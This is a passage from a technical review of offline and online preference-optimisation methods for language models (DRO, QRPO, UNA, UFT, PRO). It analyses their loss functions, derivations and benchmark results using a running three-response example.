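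V(x) resembles the baseline that many reinforcement-learning methods subtract from rewards to reduce noise, but Richemond and colleagues point out that in DRO, removing V(x) or using the wrong one would bias the update. Reinforcement learning normally updates the policy on responses that the policy has just produced. Adding a constant to every reward then has no effect on the average update, because the policy's probabilities add up to one and so cannot all rise together. DRO learns from a fixed dataset, where the policy does not control how often each response appears, so the effect of a constant does not average out.

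They prove that the best policy and the true constant are the only combination that minimises the loss, provided that the data can contain exactly those responses that the reference model can produce. This condition matters because the requirement that all the probabilities add up to one fixes V(x). Suppose the data for a prompt contain only B, with its rating of 0.75. The loss is zero if V(x) is 0.75 and the policy is unchanged, but it is also zero if V(x) is 0.5 and the implicit reward is 0.25.

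Chat logs often contain just one rated response per prompt, so the value network has to infer the level for a prompt from similar prompts. A network that memorised every rating could bring the loss to zero while the policy learned nothing. A small error in V(x) can also reverse an update, as it would for B if V(x) were 0.74 instead of 0.81. Richemond and colleagues derive a limit on how far an error in V(x) can move the policy's log-probabilities, and this limit grows as β shrinks.

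With two rated responses to a prompt, the value network is unnecessary. Setting V(x) to its best value for the current policy turns the loss into a squared difference between the gap in explicit rewards and the gap in implicit rewards, so the constant cancels as it does in DPO. Richemond and colleagues also tried a single-response version without a value network, which compares responses to different prompts within a batch. It improved on the starting model but did worse than the version with the network.

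The experiments used the UltraFeedback ratings and T5, a family of older Google models. Another Google model, PaLM 2, judged the answers. DRO beat KTO in 63.4% of comparisons with the 770-million-parameter model and in 57.5% with the 3-billion-parameter model. Richemond and colleagues tried three values of β for KTO and kept the best, while they ran DRO at a default value. But KTO used only thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels, which the experimenters made by checking whether each rating was above the batch average, whereas DRO used the ratings themselves. Some of DRO's advantage may come from these more detailed labels.

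A smaller experiment tests the constant more directly. After a shortened training run, DRO with a separate value network beat the starting model in 76.6% of comparisons. The win rate fell to 72.1% when all prompts in a batch had to share one value. This supports a constant that varies by prompt, whereas KTO's z₀ is a single number for each microbatch. The separate network also seems hard to avoid, because the win rate was only 55.5% when the policy's own network had to produce the values too.

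Richemond and colleagues motivate DRO with the abundance of thumbs-up data, but they did not test it on real feedback of this kind. Their dataset could also include several responses to the same prompt, which makes V(x) easier to learn. They acknowledge that the study covers few tasks and only small models.

### QRPO makes the constant the same for every prompt

Matrenok and colleagues propose Quantile Reward Policy Optimization (QRPO), which needs no value network. QRPO replaces each response's reward with its quantile, q(x, y), the share of the reference model's responses to the same prompt that score no higher. A response that scores at least as well as 90% of them gets a new reward of 0.9.

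If ties are rare, the new rewards of the reference model's responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1 on every prompt, just as a tenth of the runners in any race finish in the slowest tenth. The average of exp(q/β) over an even spread is a simple integral:

Z = ∫₀¹ exp(t/β) dt = β(exp(1/β) − 1)

This expression contains only β, so one constant serves all prompts. QRPO then minimises the same kind of squared error as DRO:

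L_QRPO = [q(x, y) − β log Z − r̂(y)]²

At β = 0.1 the constant is 0.77, so a response becomes more likely only if it scores at least as well as 77% of the reference model's responses. The best possible response gets a target of 0.23, which raises its probability tenfold, while a median response gets −0.27, which cuts its probability to about a fifteenth. Matrenok and colleagues compare the resulting policy to drawing about 1/β + 1 responses from the reference model, or 11 at this β, and keeping the best one.

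The quantiles still need estimating. Before training, the developers generate responses to each prompt with the reference model, score them, and calculate what fraction score no higher than the training response. Matrenok and colleagues used between 1 and 20 generated responses per prompt. The estimated quantiles are noisy too, but the noise is not exponentiated, so it is far less harmful than noise in Z(x).

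This procedure limits how QRPO can use human feedback. The newly generated responses need scores, but a log of ratings or thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes covers only the responses that people saw. In practice, the method needs a reward model or an automatic test, such as running generated code to see whether it works.

Thumbs ratings also violate the assumption of an even spread, because they have only two values. For rewards with few possible values, Matrenok and colleagues derive a separate version that estimates the constant directly. The running example has only three responses, with quantiles of 1 for A, 0.5 for B and 0.2 for C, so the true Z at β = 1 is 2.10, while the formula for an even spread gives 1.72.

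Matrenok and colleagues' description of QRPO as learning from absolute rewards is only partly accurate. If A, B and C had ratings of 0.2, 0.15 and 0.1, their quantiles would be the same as before. The method keeps a response's rank among the reference model's answers and discards the size of the gaps and the overall level of the ratings. With a single reference response, the estimated quantile can only be 0 or 1, so each training example amounts to a comparison with one other response. QRPO still differs from DPO in an important way, because it sets a target for each response's implicit reward, while DPO only compares the implicit rewards of two responses.

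The experiments compared QRPO with DPO, SimPO and REBEL, which all use pairs. SimPO's loss is similar to DPO's but replaces the implicit reward with the average log-probability per token. REBEL fits the gap between two implicit rewards to the gap between two explicit ones, so it uses the size of the gap but doesn't need the constant. Matrenok and colleagues trained 225 models with each method and used the same reward model to supply the scores or preferences for all four.

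On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model judges answers to general requests, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on UltraFeedback prompts did best with QRPO. Its win rate, adjusted for answer length, was 49.8% with QRPO, 47.0% with SimPO, 39.5% with REBEL and 39.4% with DPO. The advantage did not hold for a Mistral model trained on the same dataset, which scored 38.8% with each of QRPO, SimPO and DPO.

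Programming gives a clearer test of numerical rewards. On problems from the website LeetCode, where the reward was the share of test cases that a program passed, training raised the average pass rate from 20.9% to 32.7% with QRPO, 30.2% with DPO and 26.1% with REBEL. QRPO's lead over DPO is only modestly larger than the variation between runs. REBEL did worse than DPO even though it used the reward gaps that DPO ignored, so extra numerical detail did not guarantee a better policy. QRPO both sets a target for each response and converts rewards to quantiles, so it is unclear how much each contributed to its gain.

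In these experiments, the best QRPO models needed only one reference response per prompt on one chat dataset and three on UltraFeedback. Using more reference responses helped when the training responses came from the reference model itself, but made little difference when the training responses came from a stronger model. Quantiles become less informative as the policy improves far beyond the reference model, so Matrenok and colleagues suggest updating the reference model between rounds. They did not compare QRPO with DRO, which had no public implementation, or with KTO.

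### Pointwise losses on pairwise data

Comparisons make the constant unnecessary, but a developer could still train on them with a pointwise loss, which treats the winner and the loser as separate examples. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, tested how much this hurts performance. They compared four pairwise losses with four pointwise ones on the same preference pairs, starting from the same fine-tuned models. They tried at least six values of β and several learning rates for most of the losses, and added a β to the two that lacked one. The main experiments used Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and additional experiments used Mistral and Qwen models.

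The results for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, trained on UltraFeedback, are win rates in per cent. The AlpacaEval 2 win rates are again adjusted for length. ArenaHard is a similar benchmark with harder prompts.

| Loss | Type | AlpacaEval 2 | ArenaHard |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Pairwise | 26.82 | 19.0 |
| IPO | Pairwise | 28.18 | 19.1 |
| SimPO | Pairwise | 27.65 | 21.5 |
| ORPO | Pairwise | 28.25 | 20.9 |
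| APO-Zero | Pointwise | 23.15 | 17.3 |
| NCA | Pointwise | 23.21 | 15.1 |
| Cal-DPO | Pointwise | 23.19 | 15.2 |
| ASFT | Pointwise | 20.82 | 13.5 |

Every pairwise loss beat every pointwise loss on both benchmarks, by an average of 5.13 and 4.85 percentage points. Of the 70 ways to split the eight losses into two groups of four, this split gives the largest lead on both benchmarks. Luck in tuning doesn't seem to explain the result, since the ordering on AlpacaEval 2 also holds for the average of each loss's three best configurations. With the 3-billion-parameter model, the leads shrank to 0.49 and 1.40 points. On the simpler task of summarising Reddit posts, nearly all the losses had win rates above 90%.

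Mathematics problems, which did not need a language model as judge, showed a similar pattern. With the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the results of the pairwise and pointwise losses overlapped. With the 14-billion-parameter model, the pairwise losses averaged 32.3% correct and the pointwise losses 30.8%. The cleanest test kept the formula for scoring a response fixed and changed only whether the loss used the difference between two scores or each score separately. With AlphaPO's formula, the larger model got 31.6% correct with the pairwise loss and 29.2% with the pointwise loss.

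Gorbatovski and colleagues attribute the gap to the overall level of the scores on each prompt. Suppose the winner of a pair scores 2 and the loser scores 1. DPO's loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so it stays at 0.31 if both drop by 1.5. A pointwise loss of −log σ(winner's score) − log σ(−loser's score) falls from 1.44 to 0.95 after the same drop, although the ranking and the difference have not changed. Training on the pointwise loss therefore pushes the model to adjust the level of its scores on every prompt. The researchers propose that this takes up capacity the model could have used to rank responses correctly.

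To test this, they trained tiny neural networks on 2,000 artificial prompts with two responses each. In one version, they added the same amount to both responses' scores on about half of the prompts, which changed the level of the scores but not the rankings. Without this addition, networks trained with pairwise and pointwise losses ranked responses equally well. With it, pointwise training removed more of the difference in level between prompts than pairwise training did, and networks with three hidden units ranked responses less accurately after pointwise training. The accuracy gap was unclear with one hidden unit and disappeared with more than four, when the networks had enough capacity both to remove the level differences and to rank responses.

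In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, scores varied more between prompts after pairwise training than after pointwise training, which fits this account. Measurements on the smaller model were mixed. Gorbatovski and colleagues argue that the gap appears only when a task is moderately hard for a model, which would explain why it was small for the 3-billion-parameter model and nearly absent for summaries. This is plausible but difficult to test with so few models. The toy experiment shows that the mechanism can produce a gap, but it doesn't establish that the mechanism produced most of the gap in the table.

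They limit their conclusions to offline training on a fixed set of preference pairs and do not claim that the same holds when the policy keeps generating new responses for people or models to judge. The data also limit the conclusions, because preference pairs contain no information about how good the responses to a prompt are overall, so the pointwise losses had to fit a level that the labels did not specify. These losses also treated every loser as bad, even when it was a decent answer paired with a better one. None of the four learned a constant for each prompt as DRO does, and KTO was not among them. The results are a good reason to use a pairwise loss when the data are pairs, but they don't show that independently collected ratings or thumbs-up or thumbs-down labels are worse training data, because those labels include people's judgments of the level.

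## Can every label become a target for one implicit reward?

UNA, short for Unified Alignment, takes the per-prompt constant β log Z(x) to be zero. This is the simplest guess about its value, though Wang and colleagues derive it from the usual objective and do not call it a guess. With Z(x) fixed at 1, a response's implicit reward should equal its explicit reward, and alignment becomes a regression problem. A person, a rule or a reward model gives a response a number, and training adjusts the policy until the implicit reward matches it. A rating is already a number, and a thumbs-up is easy to turn into one.

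### The proof and its free constant

The derivation starts where DPO's does, with the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence. For one prompt, both parts fit into a single sum over all possible responses:

−β Σ π(y|x) · log[π(y|x) / (πref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β))]

The next step uses the log-sum inequality, a standard result about non-negative numbers a₁, …, aₙ with sum a and b₁, …, bₙ with sum b:

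Σ aᵢ log(aᵢ/bᵢ) ≥ a log(a/b)

The two sides are equal only if the ratio aᵢ/bᵢ is the same for every i. Let the a's be the policy's probabilities, which add up to 1, and let the b's be the products πref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β), which add up to Z(x). The inequality then says that the objective can never exceed β log Z(x). The policy reaches this maximum only if its probability divided by the matching product is the same number, 1/λ, for every response. Solving for the reward gives

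r(x, y) = r̂(y) + β log λ

The proof is correct up to this point and gives another derivation of the formula for the best policy. Wang and colleagues then take what they call the special case λ = 1, which removes the last term. But λ cannot be chosen freely, because the policy's probabilities must add up to one. That constraint forces λ to equal Z(x), which the rewards determine.

The same paper comes close to acknowledging this in an appendix. It writes the reward as r̂(y) + f(x) + β log λ, where f(x) is any function of the prompt, and shows that the last two terms must sum to β log Z(x). Dropping both terms, as UNA does, therefore assumes that Z(x) is 1. If the number of possible responses is unlimited, the appendix also requires f(x) to be larger than the highest reward. An f(x) of zero doesn't meet this condition when scores run from 0 to 1. However, the condition is stricter than necessary,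 because bounded rewards already keep Z(x) finite.

The theorem needs no assumption if the reward is defined as the policy's own implicit reward. Z(x) is then automatically 1, and the policy is optimal for that reward. This is true of every policy, however bad, so it doesn't help find the right policy for rewards that come from outside. Wang and colleagues interpret λ = 1 as meaning that the implicit and explicit rewards are identical, which is what training is supposed to achieve.

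External rewards almost never satisfy the condition Z(x) = 1. In UNA's experiments, scores run from 0 to 1, so exp(r/β) is at least 1 for every response, and its average, Z(x), exceeds 1 unless every response scores 0. Otherwise, Z(x) can equal 1 only if some rewards are negative.

### What the regression does in the running example

With β at 1, matching the ratings of A, B and C exactly would require probabilities of 1.359, 0.635 and 0.257. These add up to 2.25, the value of Z(x), so no policy reaches zero squared error. Training can only approximate the ratings, and the result depends on both the level of the scores and how often each response appears in the data.

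| Policy | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 |
| Best policy, whatever constant is added to the scores | 0.604 | 0.282 | 0.114 |
| UNA, original scores | 0.561 | 0.294 | 0.145 |
| UNA, 1 added to every score | 0.540 | 0.297 | 0.163 |
| UNA, 1 subtracted from every score | 0.622 | 0.274 | 0.103 |
| UNA, original scores, equal numbers of A, B and C in the data | 0.495 | 0.326 | 0.178 |

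All the UNA rows minimise the plain squared error between implicit and explicit reward. Except in the last row, the responses in the data come from the reference model, so half of them are A. With the original scores, UNA moves towards the best policy but stops short of it. A more generous rater who adds 1 to every score pulls the result back towards the reference model, and a harsher one makes it overshoot. Adding a constant to every score would make no difference under the original objective.

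The last row is the strangest because A becomes slightly less likely despite having the highest possible rating. Meeting every target would require probabilities that sum to more than 1, so the policy has to fall short somewhere, and A has the largest share of the probability. The perfectly aligned policy has a larger squared error, summed over the three responses, than the untrained reference model (about 2.0 compared with 1.6).

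Real prompts have a huge number of possible responses, and the rated ones hold a tiny share of the probability, so the policy can meet all of UNA's targets by taking probability from text that nobody rated. The rated responses then have the right probabilities relative to one another, but not relative to everything else. At β = 0.03, the value Wang and colleagues used for scores, the target for a response with a score of 1 is 3 × 10¹⁴ times its starting probability. Over 300 tokens (the word fragments that a model produces one at a time), this makes each token only about 12% more likely. But a poor response with a score of 0.25 should also become 4,000 times more likely, and no score on this scale sets a target below the starting probability.

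The plain squared error is DRO's loss with V(x) fixed at zero, apart from a factor of one half. DRO did worse when all prompts in a batch had to share one value, and UNA uses one value for all prompts across all batches. For future work, Wang and colleagues suggest constructing a useful f(x) and estimating a constant in advance or with a running average. A network that learned f(x) from the prompt would turn UNA into DRO.

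### One implicit reward, several losses

For pairs, UNA begins with a loss that maximises the gap r̂(y₁) − r̂(y₂) between the implicit rewards of the preferred and rejected responses. On its own, this loss would widen the gap at a constant rate without limit. Wang and colleagues then apply log σ to the gap, which produces the DPO loss. They correctly describe UNA and DPO as mathematically equivalent on pairs, but the equivalence holds only because UNA adopts DPO's loss. It does not rely on the new theorem or on an explicit reward.

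A thumbs-up becomes a target of 1 and a thumbs-down a target of 0. An implicit reward can be any number, so it first needs squeezing into the range from 0 to 1. If the logistic function does this, the two losses that Wang and colleagues tried are

Squared error: (σ(r̂(y)) − label)²

Cross-entropy: −log σ(r̂(y)) for a thumbs-up, −log σ(−r̂(y)) for a thumbs-down

At the start of training, the coefficient on a thumbs-up is 0.25β with squared error, the same as in KTO with equal weights, and 0.5β with cross-entropy. With squared error, as with KTO, the coefficient shrinks toward zero for responses with very high or very low implicit rewards. With cross-entropy, it stays large for a good response that the policy has made unlikely.

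These losses handle contradictory labels better than KTO does. If a share q of the labels on a response are thumbs-up, the upward and downward pushes on its implicit reward balance when σ(r̂(y)) equals q. With the example's 9 good labels out of 20, B's implicit reward would settle at −0.20, whereas KTO would keep pushing it down. This advantage requires repeated labels on the same response, because a single thumbs-up would keep pushing the implicit reward up without limit.

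For scores, UNA uses the squared error between the implicit and explicit rewards. Wang and colleagues rule out cross-entropy because scores are not binary, although cross-entropy also works with fractional targets such as 0.75.

The original paper notes that implicit and explicit rewards may lie on different scales, such as −1 to 1 and 0 to 100, and that developers typically normalise both before taking the difference. It never names the function, so it is unclear how the implicit reward is normalised for scores. The best hint is a derivation in the follow-up paper, *UFT*, which supposes that a logistic function turns the implicit reward into a number between 0 and 1.

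Without the logistic function, training toward a rating of 0.25 would make the response somewhat more likely. With it, the target for r̂ is log(s/(1 − s)) for a score s, so a rating of 0.25 has a target of −1.10 and training would make the response less likely. The target is zero for 0.5, 1.10 for 0.75 and infinite for 1. The function therefore sets a fixed reference point at 0.5, which is far more sensible than 0 but still the same for every prompt. In the example, B would need a probability of 0.9 to meet its target at β = 1, which would leave at most 0.1 for A, the better answer.

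UNA thus uses one reward for all three label types, which is the weakest form of unification. It comes closer to a shared loss for pointwise feedback, because binary labels and ratings can use the same squared error if they are normalised the same way, but that loss does not cover pairs. A developer who wants to train on all three types at once must also decide how much weight to give a pair relative to a rating, and find one β that suits every loss. The experiments used a β of 0.01 for binary labels and 0.03 for the other types.

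### Online UNA and PPO

UNA also has an online version, in which the policy generates new answers during training instead of learning from a fixed dataset. It is meant to replace PPO (proximal policy optimization), the algorithm developers commonly use for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In PPO, the policy answers a prompt, a reward model scores the answer, and another network, the value model, predicts the score. PPO then updates the policy in limited steps to make answers that score above the prediction more likely. Online UNA generates and scores answers in the same way but needs no value model. It trains the policy to shrink the squared difference between each answer's implicit reward and the reward model's score.

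Wang and colleagues say that this turns an unstable reinforcement-learning problem into a stable supervised one, but online UNA is still a basic form of policy-gradient reinforcement learning. If training uses plain squared error and treats the newly generated answers as fixed data, the coefficient on each answer is 2β · [r(x, y) − r̂(y)]. Averaged over the policy's own answers, this update points in exactly the direction that increases the original objective. Unlike PPO, online UNA has no value model to reduce noise.

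Because the answers come from the current policy, the wrong value of Z(x) adds noise to the update but no bias, so the method can work despite the problem with its proof. In the example, the first update has positive coefficients for A, B and C, in proportion to 1, 0.75 and 0.25, but B's probability still falls slightly, as it should, because the update pushes A up more strongly. None of this carries over if the implicit reward is passed through a logistic function, and the paper doesn't discuss normalisation, so it is unclear whether this happens.

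The experiment trained an instruction-tuned, 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on prompts from HelpSteer2, using a 3-billion-parameter reward model. At the same batch size, 20,000 training steps on eight A100 GPUs took about 6.5 hours with UNA and 8 hours with RLHF. The reduction in training time of roughly a fifth is believable because UNA runs and updates one fewer model.

The gains in quality are much harder to see. On the newer of two benchmark collections run by the company Hugging Face, the average was 29.14 before training, 29.12 after RLHF and 29.15 after UNA. On the older collection, it was 58.34, 58.19 and 58.57. On MT-Bench, in which a language model grades conversations out of 10, both methods lowered the score, from 6.83 before training to 6.60 after RLHF and 6.71 after UNA. Wang and colleagues count UNA as better than RLHF, and its averages here are higher, but neither method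 changed the model much. The penalty may be the reason. They set β to 10 for RLHF and 30 for UNA, and at 30, even for an answer with a reward of 3, the training target is to make that answer only about 11% more likely.

### Responses that the reference model finds unlikely

Another objection, from Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025) in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*, is that the regression becomes unstable when the reference model gives a good response almost no probability. The response's implicit reward then heads towards infinity, because πref(y|x) is in the denominator. They call this problem support mismatch.

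For training on a fixed dataset, the danger seems to be the opposite, that fitting a score may barely change what the policy writes. At the start, the policy gives the response the same tiny probability as the reference model, so the ratio is 1 and the implicit reward is zero. Suppose the probability is 10⁻¹⁰⁰, which is not unusual for a text of a few hundred words. Fitting a score of 1 at β = 0.03 raises it to about 3 × 10⁻⁸⁶, so the policy will still practically never write that text unless training on it also makes similar texts more likely. The original objective has the same limitation when rewards are bounded, because its best policy also multiplies the reference probabilities by a bounded factor.

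The objection is stronger in online training, where the policy may drift and write an answer to which the reference model assigns almost zero probability. The implicit reward is then very large, and so is the coefficient, because squared error doesn't limit it. The KL penalty is meant to pull the policy back, but a single such answer could still dominate a small batch.

Srivastava and Aggarwal also see a "functional ceiling" in UNA. Squared error penalises a policy for overshooting its target, so they expect UNA to discourage strategies better than any in the training data. Any penalty for leaving the reference model creates some ceiling, including the penalty in the original objective. Unlike that objective's ceiling, UNA's doesn't depend on the other possible answers to a prompt. A perfect answer gets the same target whether the reference model nearly always gets the prompt right or nearly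 always gets it wrong.

### The HelpSteer2 experiments

In the offline experiments, Wang and colleagues trained the base version of Mistral 7B on HelpSteer2 using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest unchanged. For binary labels, they marked the chosen response in each pair 1 and the rejected one 0. For scores, they scaled the human ratings of five attributes to between 0 and 1 and combined them with fixed weights. All three label types therefore came from one dataset, but each run used only one type, so the experiments do not test training on a mix of them.

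In the results below, IFEval tests whether a model obeys instructions that a program can check, and TruthfulQA tests whether it avoids common misconceptions. Separate averages cover six tasks from Hugging Face's newer collection and six from its older one. The AlpacaEval win rates are again adjusted for length.

| Training | IFEval | TruthfulQA | Newer average | Older average | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
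| None | 23.22 | 42.58 | 28.61 | 60.93 | 0.31 |
| DPO on pairs | 26.30 | 44.75 | 28.53 | 62.26 | 3.67 |
| KTO on binary labels | 24.18 | 47.72 | 28.56 | 62.74 | 4.46 |
| UNA on binary labels, squared error | 26.10 | 48.23 | 28.88 | 63.12 | 5.54 |
| UNA on binary labels, cross-entropy | 26.49 | 48.33 | 28.93 | 63.06 | 7.41 |
| UNA on scores | 37.25 | 55.09 | 30.92 | 64.35 | 8.78 |

Wang and colleagues also label the DPO row "UNA-pairwise". The two methods have the same loss on pairwise data, so the row isn't evidence for UNA there. On binary labels, UNA beats KTO by less than half a point on both averages, but by more on AlpacaEval.

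The score variant stands out, and Wang and colleagues recommend using precise scores whenever they are available. But that variant also had a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵, six times the rate of all the others. The learning rate sets the size of each training step, so the model trained on scores may have moved further from its starting point. A DPO run at the higher rate would have helped to separate the effect of the scores from the effect of the learning rate. On the newer collection, about 90% of the score variant's advantage over cross-entropy on binary labels also comes from one task, IFEval. On the other five tasks, the model trained on scores averages 29.66, about the same as the untrained model's 29.69.

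Results in the follow-up paper are another reason for caution. For that paper, the same group trained Mistral 7B on example answers before applying each method with HelpSteer2. UNA reached 26.82 on IFEval and DPO 26.64, so the 11-point lead had nearly disappeared. With the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, UNA was again well ahead, at 57.33 against 47.48 for DPO. Any benefit from UNA seems to depend heavily on the starting model and the settings.

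### Demonstrations as perfect scores

Two proposals extend the same idea to demonstrations, which are answers that a model should learn to imitate. Developers normally use demonstrations in an earlier stage called supervised fine-tuning, which maximises log π(y|x) for each one. ULMA, a 2023 method that predates UNA, introduced a pointwise version of DPO for binary and continuous labels and combined it with learning from demonstrations in a single step. It focused on pointwise feedback, so it did not aim to unify all three label types.

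UFT (Unified Fine-Tuning) adds demonstrations to UNA by giving each one a score of 1. With the logistic function, the loss is (σ(r̂(y)) − 1)². This loss keeps falling as the implicit reward r̂(y) rises, so minimizing it makes the demonstration more likely, as supervised fine-tuning does. *UFT* attributes the method's advantage over supervised fine-tuning to a KL term that keeps the policy close to the pretrained model. The formula doesn't really support this, because no finite value of r̂(y) balances imitation against closeness to the pretrained model. The gradient does shrink as the implicit reward grows, which could have a similar effect in a short training run.

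When trained only on 20,000 conversations from the UltraChat dataset, Mistral 7B did slightly better with UFT than with supervised fine-tuning. UFT averaged 64.25 against 63.17 on the older collection of tests and 30.09 against 29.87 on the newer one. The gain on the older collection came almost entirely from a 6-point improvement on the mathematics test GSM8K. Qwen scored about the same with both methods.

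The larger claim is that training in one stage works better than training in two. Mistral scored 46.03 on IFEval after training on the 20,000 conversations and 20,000 rated HelpSteer2 responses together. It scored no higher than 27 with any of the three sequential recipes, which applied DPO, KTO or UNA after supervised fine-tuning. Adding more demonstrations to the mixture did not help much. As their number rose from 16,000 to 260,000, the TruthfulQA score fell from 56.69 to 50.17, and the IFEval score fluctuated without a trend.

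However, the sequential Mistral baselines look suspiciously weak. Supervised fine-tuning raised the model's MT-Bench score from 3.15 to 6.33, but adding DPO dropped it to 4.81, even though DPO without supervised fine-tuning scored 6.10 in the UNA experiments. The average length of AlpacaEval answers also grew from 908 characters to more than 5,600, close to the untrained model's 6,554, as if the second stage had undone the first. The Qwen baselines show no such collapse, and UFT's lead over them is smaller. UFT averaged 52.39 on the newer collection, compared with 51.13 for supervised fine-tuning followed by UNA, and their AlpacaEval win rates were 13.79 and 13.75.

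## Can the DPO loss be rewritten to accept any label?

UNA keeps DPO's loss for comparisons and adds separate regression losses for thumbs-up or thumbs-down labels and ratings. Guo and colleagues instead show that the DPO loss is the sum of two terms, only one of which contains the labels. In that term, each response has its own score, which could also come from a thumbs-up or a rating. Their method, Proximalized Preference Optimization (PRO), uses the same split to fix a weakness of DPO.

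### Likelihood underdetermination

DPO's loss determines the gap between the log-probabilities of two responses but not how high or low both are. Suppose annotators in the running example compare only A and B, and prefer A 80% of the time. With β at 1, the loss is lowest when r̂(A) exceeds r̂(B) by 1.39. A policy that gives A, B and C the probabilities 0.60, 0.09 and 0.31 has that gap. A policy with 0.20, 0.03 and 0.77 has the same gap and the same DPO loss, even though it mostly gives C, the answer that users disliked.

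Comparing C with the others would determine their absolute probabilities in this example, because the three must add up to one. That doesn't work for a language model, because annotators can label only a tiny fraction of the texts it could write.

Several groups had already found that, in practice, DPO often makes both responses in a pair less likely, including the preferred one. Guo and colleagues explain that after supervised fine-tuning, both responses are far more likely than meaningless text, so their probabilities can fall a long way, and updates on other examples make the policy partly forget them. Once the gap between the two responses is large, the coefficient on the pair is close to zero, so training on that pair does little to raise their probabilities again. The lost probability goes to texts that nobody has judged.

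Earlier explanations focused on how training unfolds, for example on how similar the two responses in a pair are. Guo and colleagues instead look for the cause in the loss itself. They worry that earlier fixes, which added an imitation or regression term to DPO, could work against the original aim of alignment.

### Splitting the loss in two

Their first theorem concerns an idealised DPO loss. It draws two responses independently from a distribution μ and assumes that p(y₁ ≻ y₂), the rate at which people prefer y₁ to y₂, is known for every pair:

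L_DPO = −E[p(y₁ ≻ y₂) · log σ(r̂(y₁) − r̂(y₂))]

The theorem states that this loss has the same gradient as

−β · E[s(y) · log π(y)] + ½ · E[KL(½ ‖ σ(r̂(y₁) − r̂(y₂)))]

s(y) = (average win rate of y against responses drawn from μ) − ½

KL(½ ‖ q) is the divergence between a fair coin and a coin that lands heads with probability q. It is zero when q is ½ and grows as q approaches 0 or 1.

The published proof rearranges gradients, but there is a shorter route. Since log σ(z) − log σ(−z) = z, the loss on one pair with preference rate p and implicit-reward gap z can be written as

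−p log σ(z) − (1 − p) log σ(−z) = −(p − ½) · z + KL(½ ‖ σ(z)) + log 2

For A and B, p is 0.8 and z is 1.39, so the left side is 0.50 and the right side is −0.42 + 0.22 + 0.69 = 0.49, which is equal up to rounding. Averaging over all pairs and collecting the coefficients of r̂(y) gives the score s(y).

The term with the scores makes a response more likely if it wins more than half of its comparisons and less likely if it wins fewer. The other term is a regulariser that contains no labels and is smallest when all implicit rewards are equal. If μ covers every possible response, they are equal only when the policy equals the reference model.

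Preference labels therefore affect the idealised loss only through average win rates. Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 80% of the time, and μ is uniform. All three scores are then zero, and the best policy is the reference model. Guo and colleagues suggest that PRO may handle such circular preferences better than a reward model based on Bradley–Terry, because it uses the preference signal directly. But by the theorem, DPO has the same property when every pair is compared. PRO's regulariser also uses the logistic function of a reward gap, so PRO still contains the Bradley–Terry form.

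### The scores that each label type gives

To use other labels, Guo and colleagues assume that people can report the score directly. They code a thumbs-up as +½ and a thumbs-down as −½, and treat the label as a random draw with mean s(y). They treat a rating as a noisy observation of a continuous score. In the theorem, s(y) averages zero over μ, so they subtract the prompt's average label from each pointwise label.

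Here are the scores in the running example if μ gives A, B and C equal probability. A response's comparison with itself counts as a tie in the win rates.

| Labels | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | +0.23 | −0.03 | −0.20 |
| Thumbs | +0.33 | +0.33 | −0.67 |
| Ratings | +0.33 | +0.08 | −0.42 |

B's score is negative when it comes from comparisons, because A is in the pool, and positive when it comes from thumbs or ratings. The theorem allows the loss to include a score, but it does not establish whether a thumbs-up rate and a win rate are the same quantity. Using thumbs to measure that score requires a separate assumption.

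The score from comparisons also depends on μ. B's score would be +0.10 if μ contained only B and C, and −0.11 if μ were the reference model's probabilities. No set of comparisons could have produced C's thumbs score of −0.67, because a win rate minus one half must lie between −½ and +½.

### Extending the regulariser to unlabelled responses

Real datasets usually have one comparison per prompt, not a preference rate for every pair. If both terms of the rewritten loss use only the two labelled responses, the result is ordinary DPO, which leaves the level undetermined. Guo and colleagues attribute this to the regulariser, which depends only on the gap between the two responses when it is computed on just those two.

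The paper contrasts it with the label term, which depends on the absolute log-probability of each response. That is true of each response alone, but the scores of the two responses are equal and opposite, so a common shift in both log-probabilities cancels out of the label term too and leaves the whole loss unchanged. The paper's remedy still works because the regulariser needs no labels, so it can include responses that nobody has judged, and these provide the fixed level that the pair lacks.

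They also multiply the regulariser by a coefficient α, which is 1 in the original loss. Suppose for simplicity that a labelled response appears in the data as often as μ expects. At the best policy, it then satisfies

α · (average of σ(r̂(y) − r̂(y′)) over y′ from μ − ½) = s(y)

The average is the win rate that the policy's implicit rewards predict for y, so training matches predicted win rates to observed ones. If a response has more labels than expected under μ, its score gets more weight.

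The right-hand side is zero for an unlabelled response, so all unlabelled responses have the same multiple of their reference probability. Responses with positive scores have a higher multiple and those with negative scores a lower one, so training can no longer raise or lower the probabilities of both labelled responses together.

Nobody can compute this regulariser over every possible text. Sampling extra responses would be slow, since generation typically takes 10 to 100 times as long as training, and the sample would still miss most texts. Guo and colleagues instead pool all unlabelled responses into one "hyper response". Its probability is 1 minus the total probability of the labelled responses, which training computes anyway. They prove that, where optimal policies exist, pooling gives each labelled response the same optimal probability as the full regulariser does, and gives the unlabelled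 responses the same total probability.

When annotators compare only A and B, C forms the pool. The pairwise version of PRO's loss treats the pool as tied with every labelled response. If all three pairs have equal weight, there is a single best policy, with probabilities of 0.656 for A, 0.171 for B and 0.173 for C. The gap between the implicit rewards of A and B is 0.83 instead of DPO's 1.39, because the artificial ties pull both rewards towards the pool's. If every annotator preferred A, the gap would stop at 1.51, whereas under DPO it would grow without limit.

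Pooling cannot control how probability moves among unlabelled responses. Guo and colleagues consider this a minor drawback, partly because the pool's total probability is fixed, so no single text's share can keep growing. But a language model's pool holds nearly all the probability before and after training, so a bad unlabelled text can still replace a good one. They also argue that most unlabelled texts start with such low probabilities that a moderate increase hardly matters. That is reasonable for any one text, but less so when a whole style of writing, such as rambling answers, becomes more common.

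### How strong the regulariser must be

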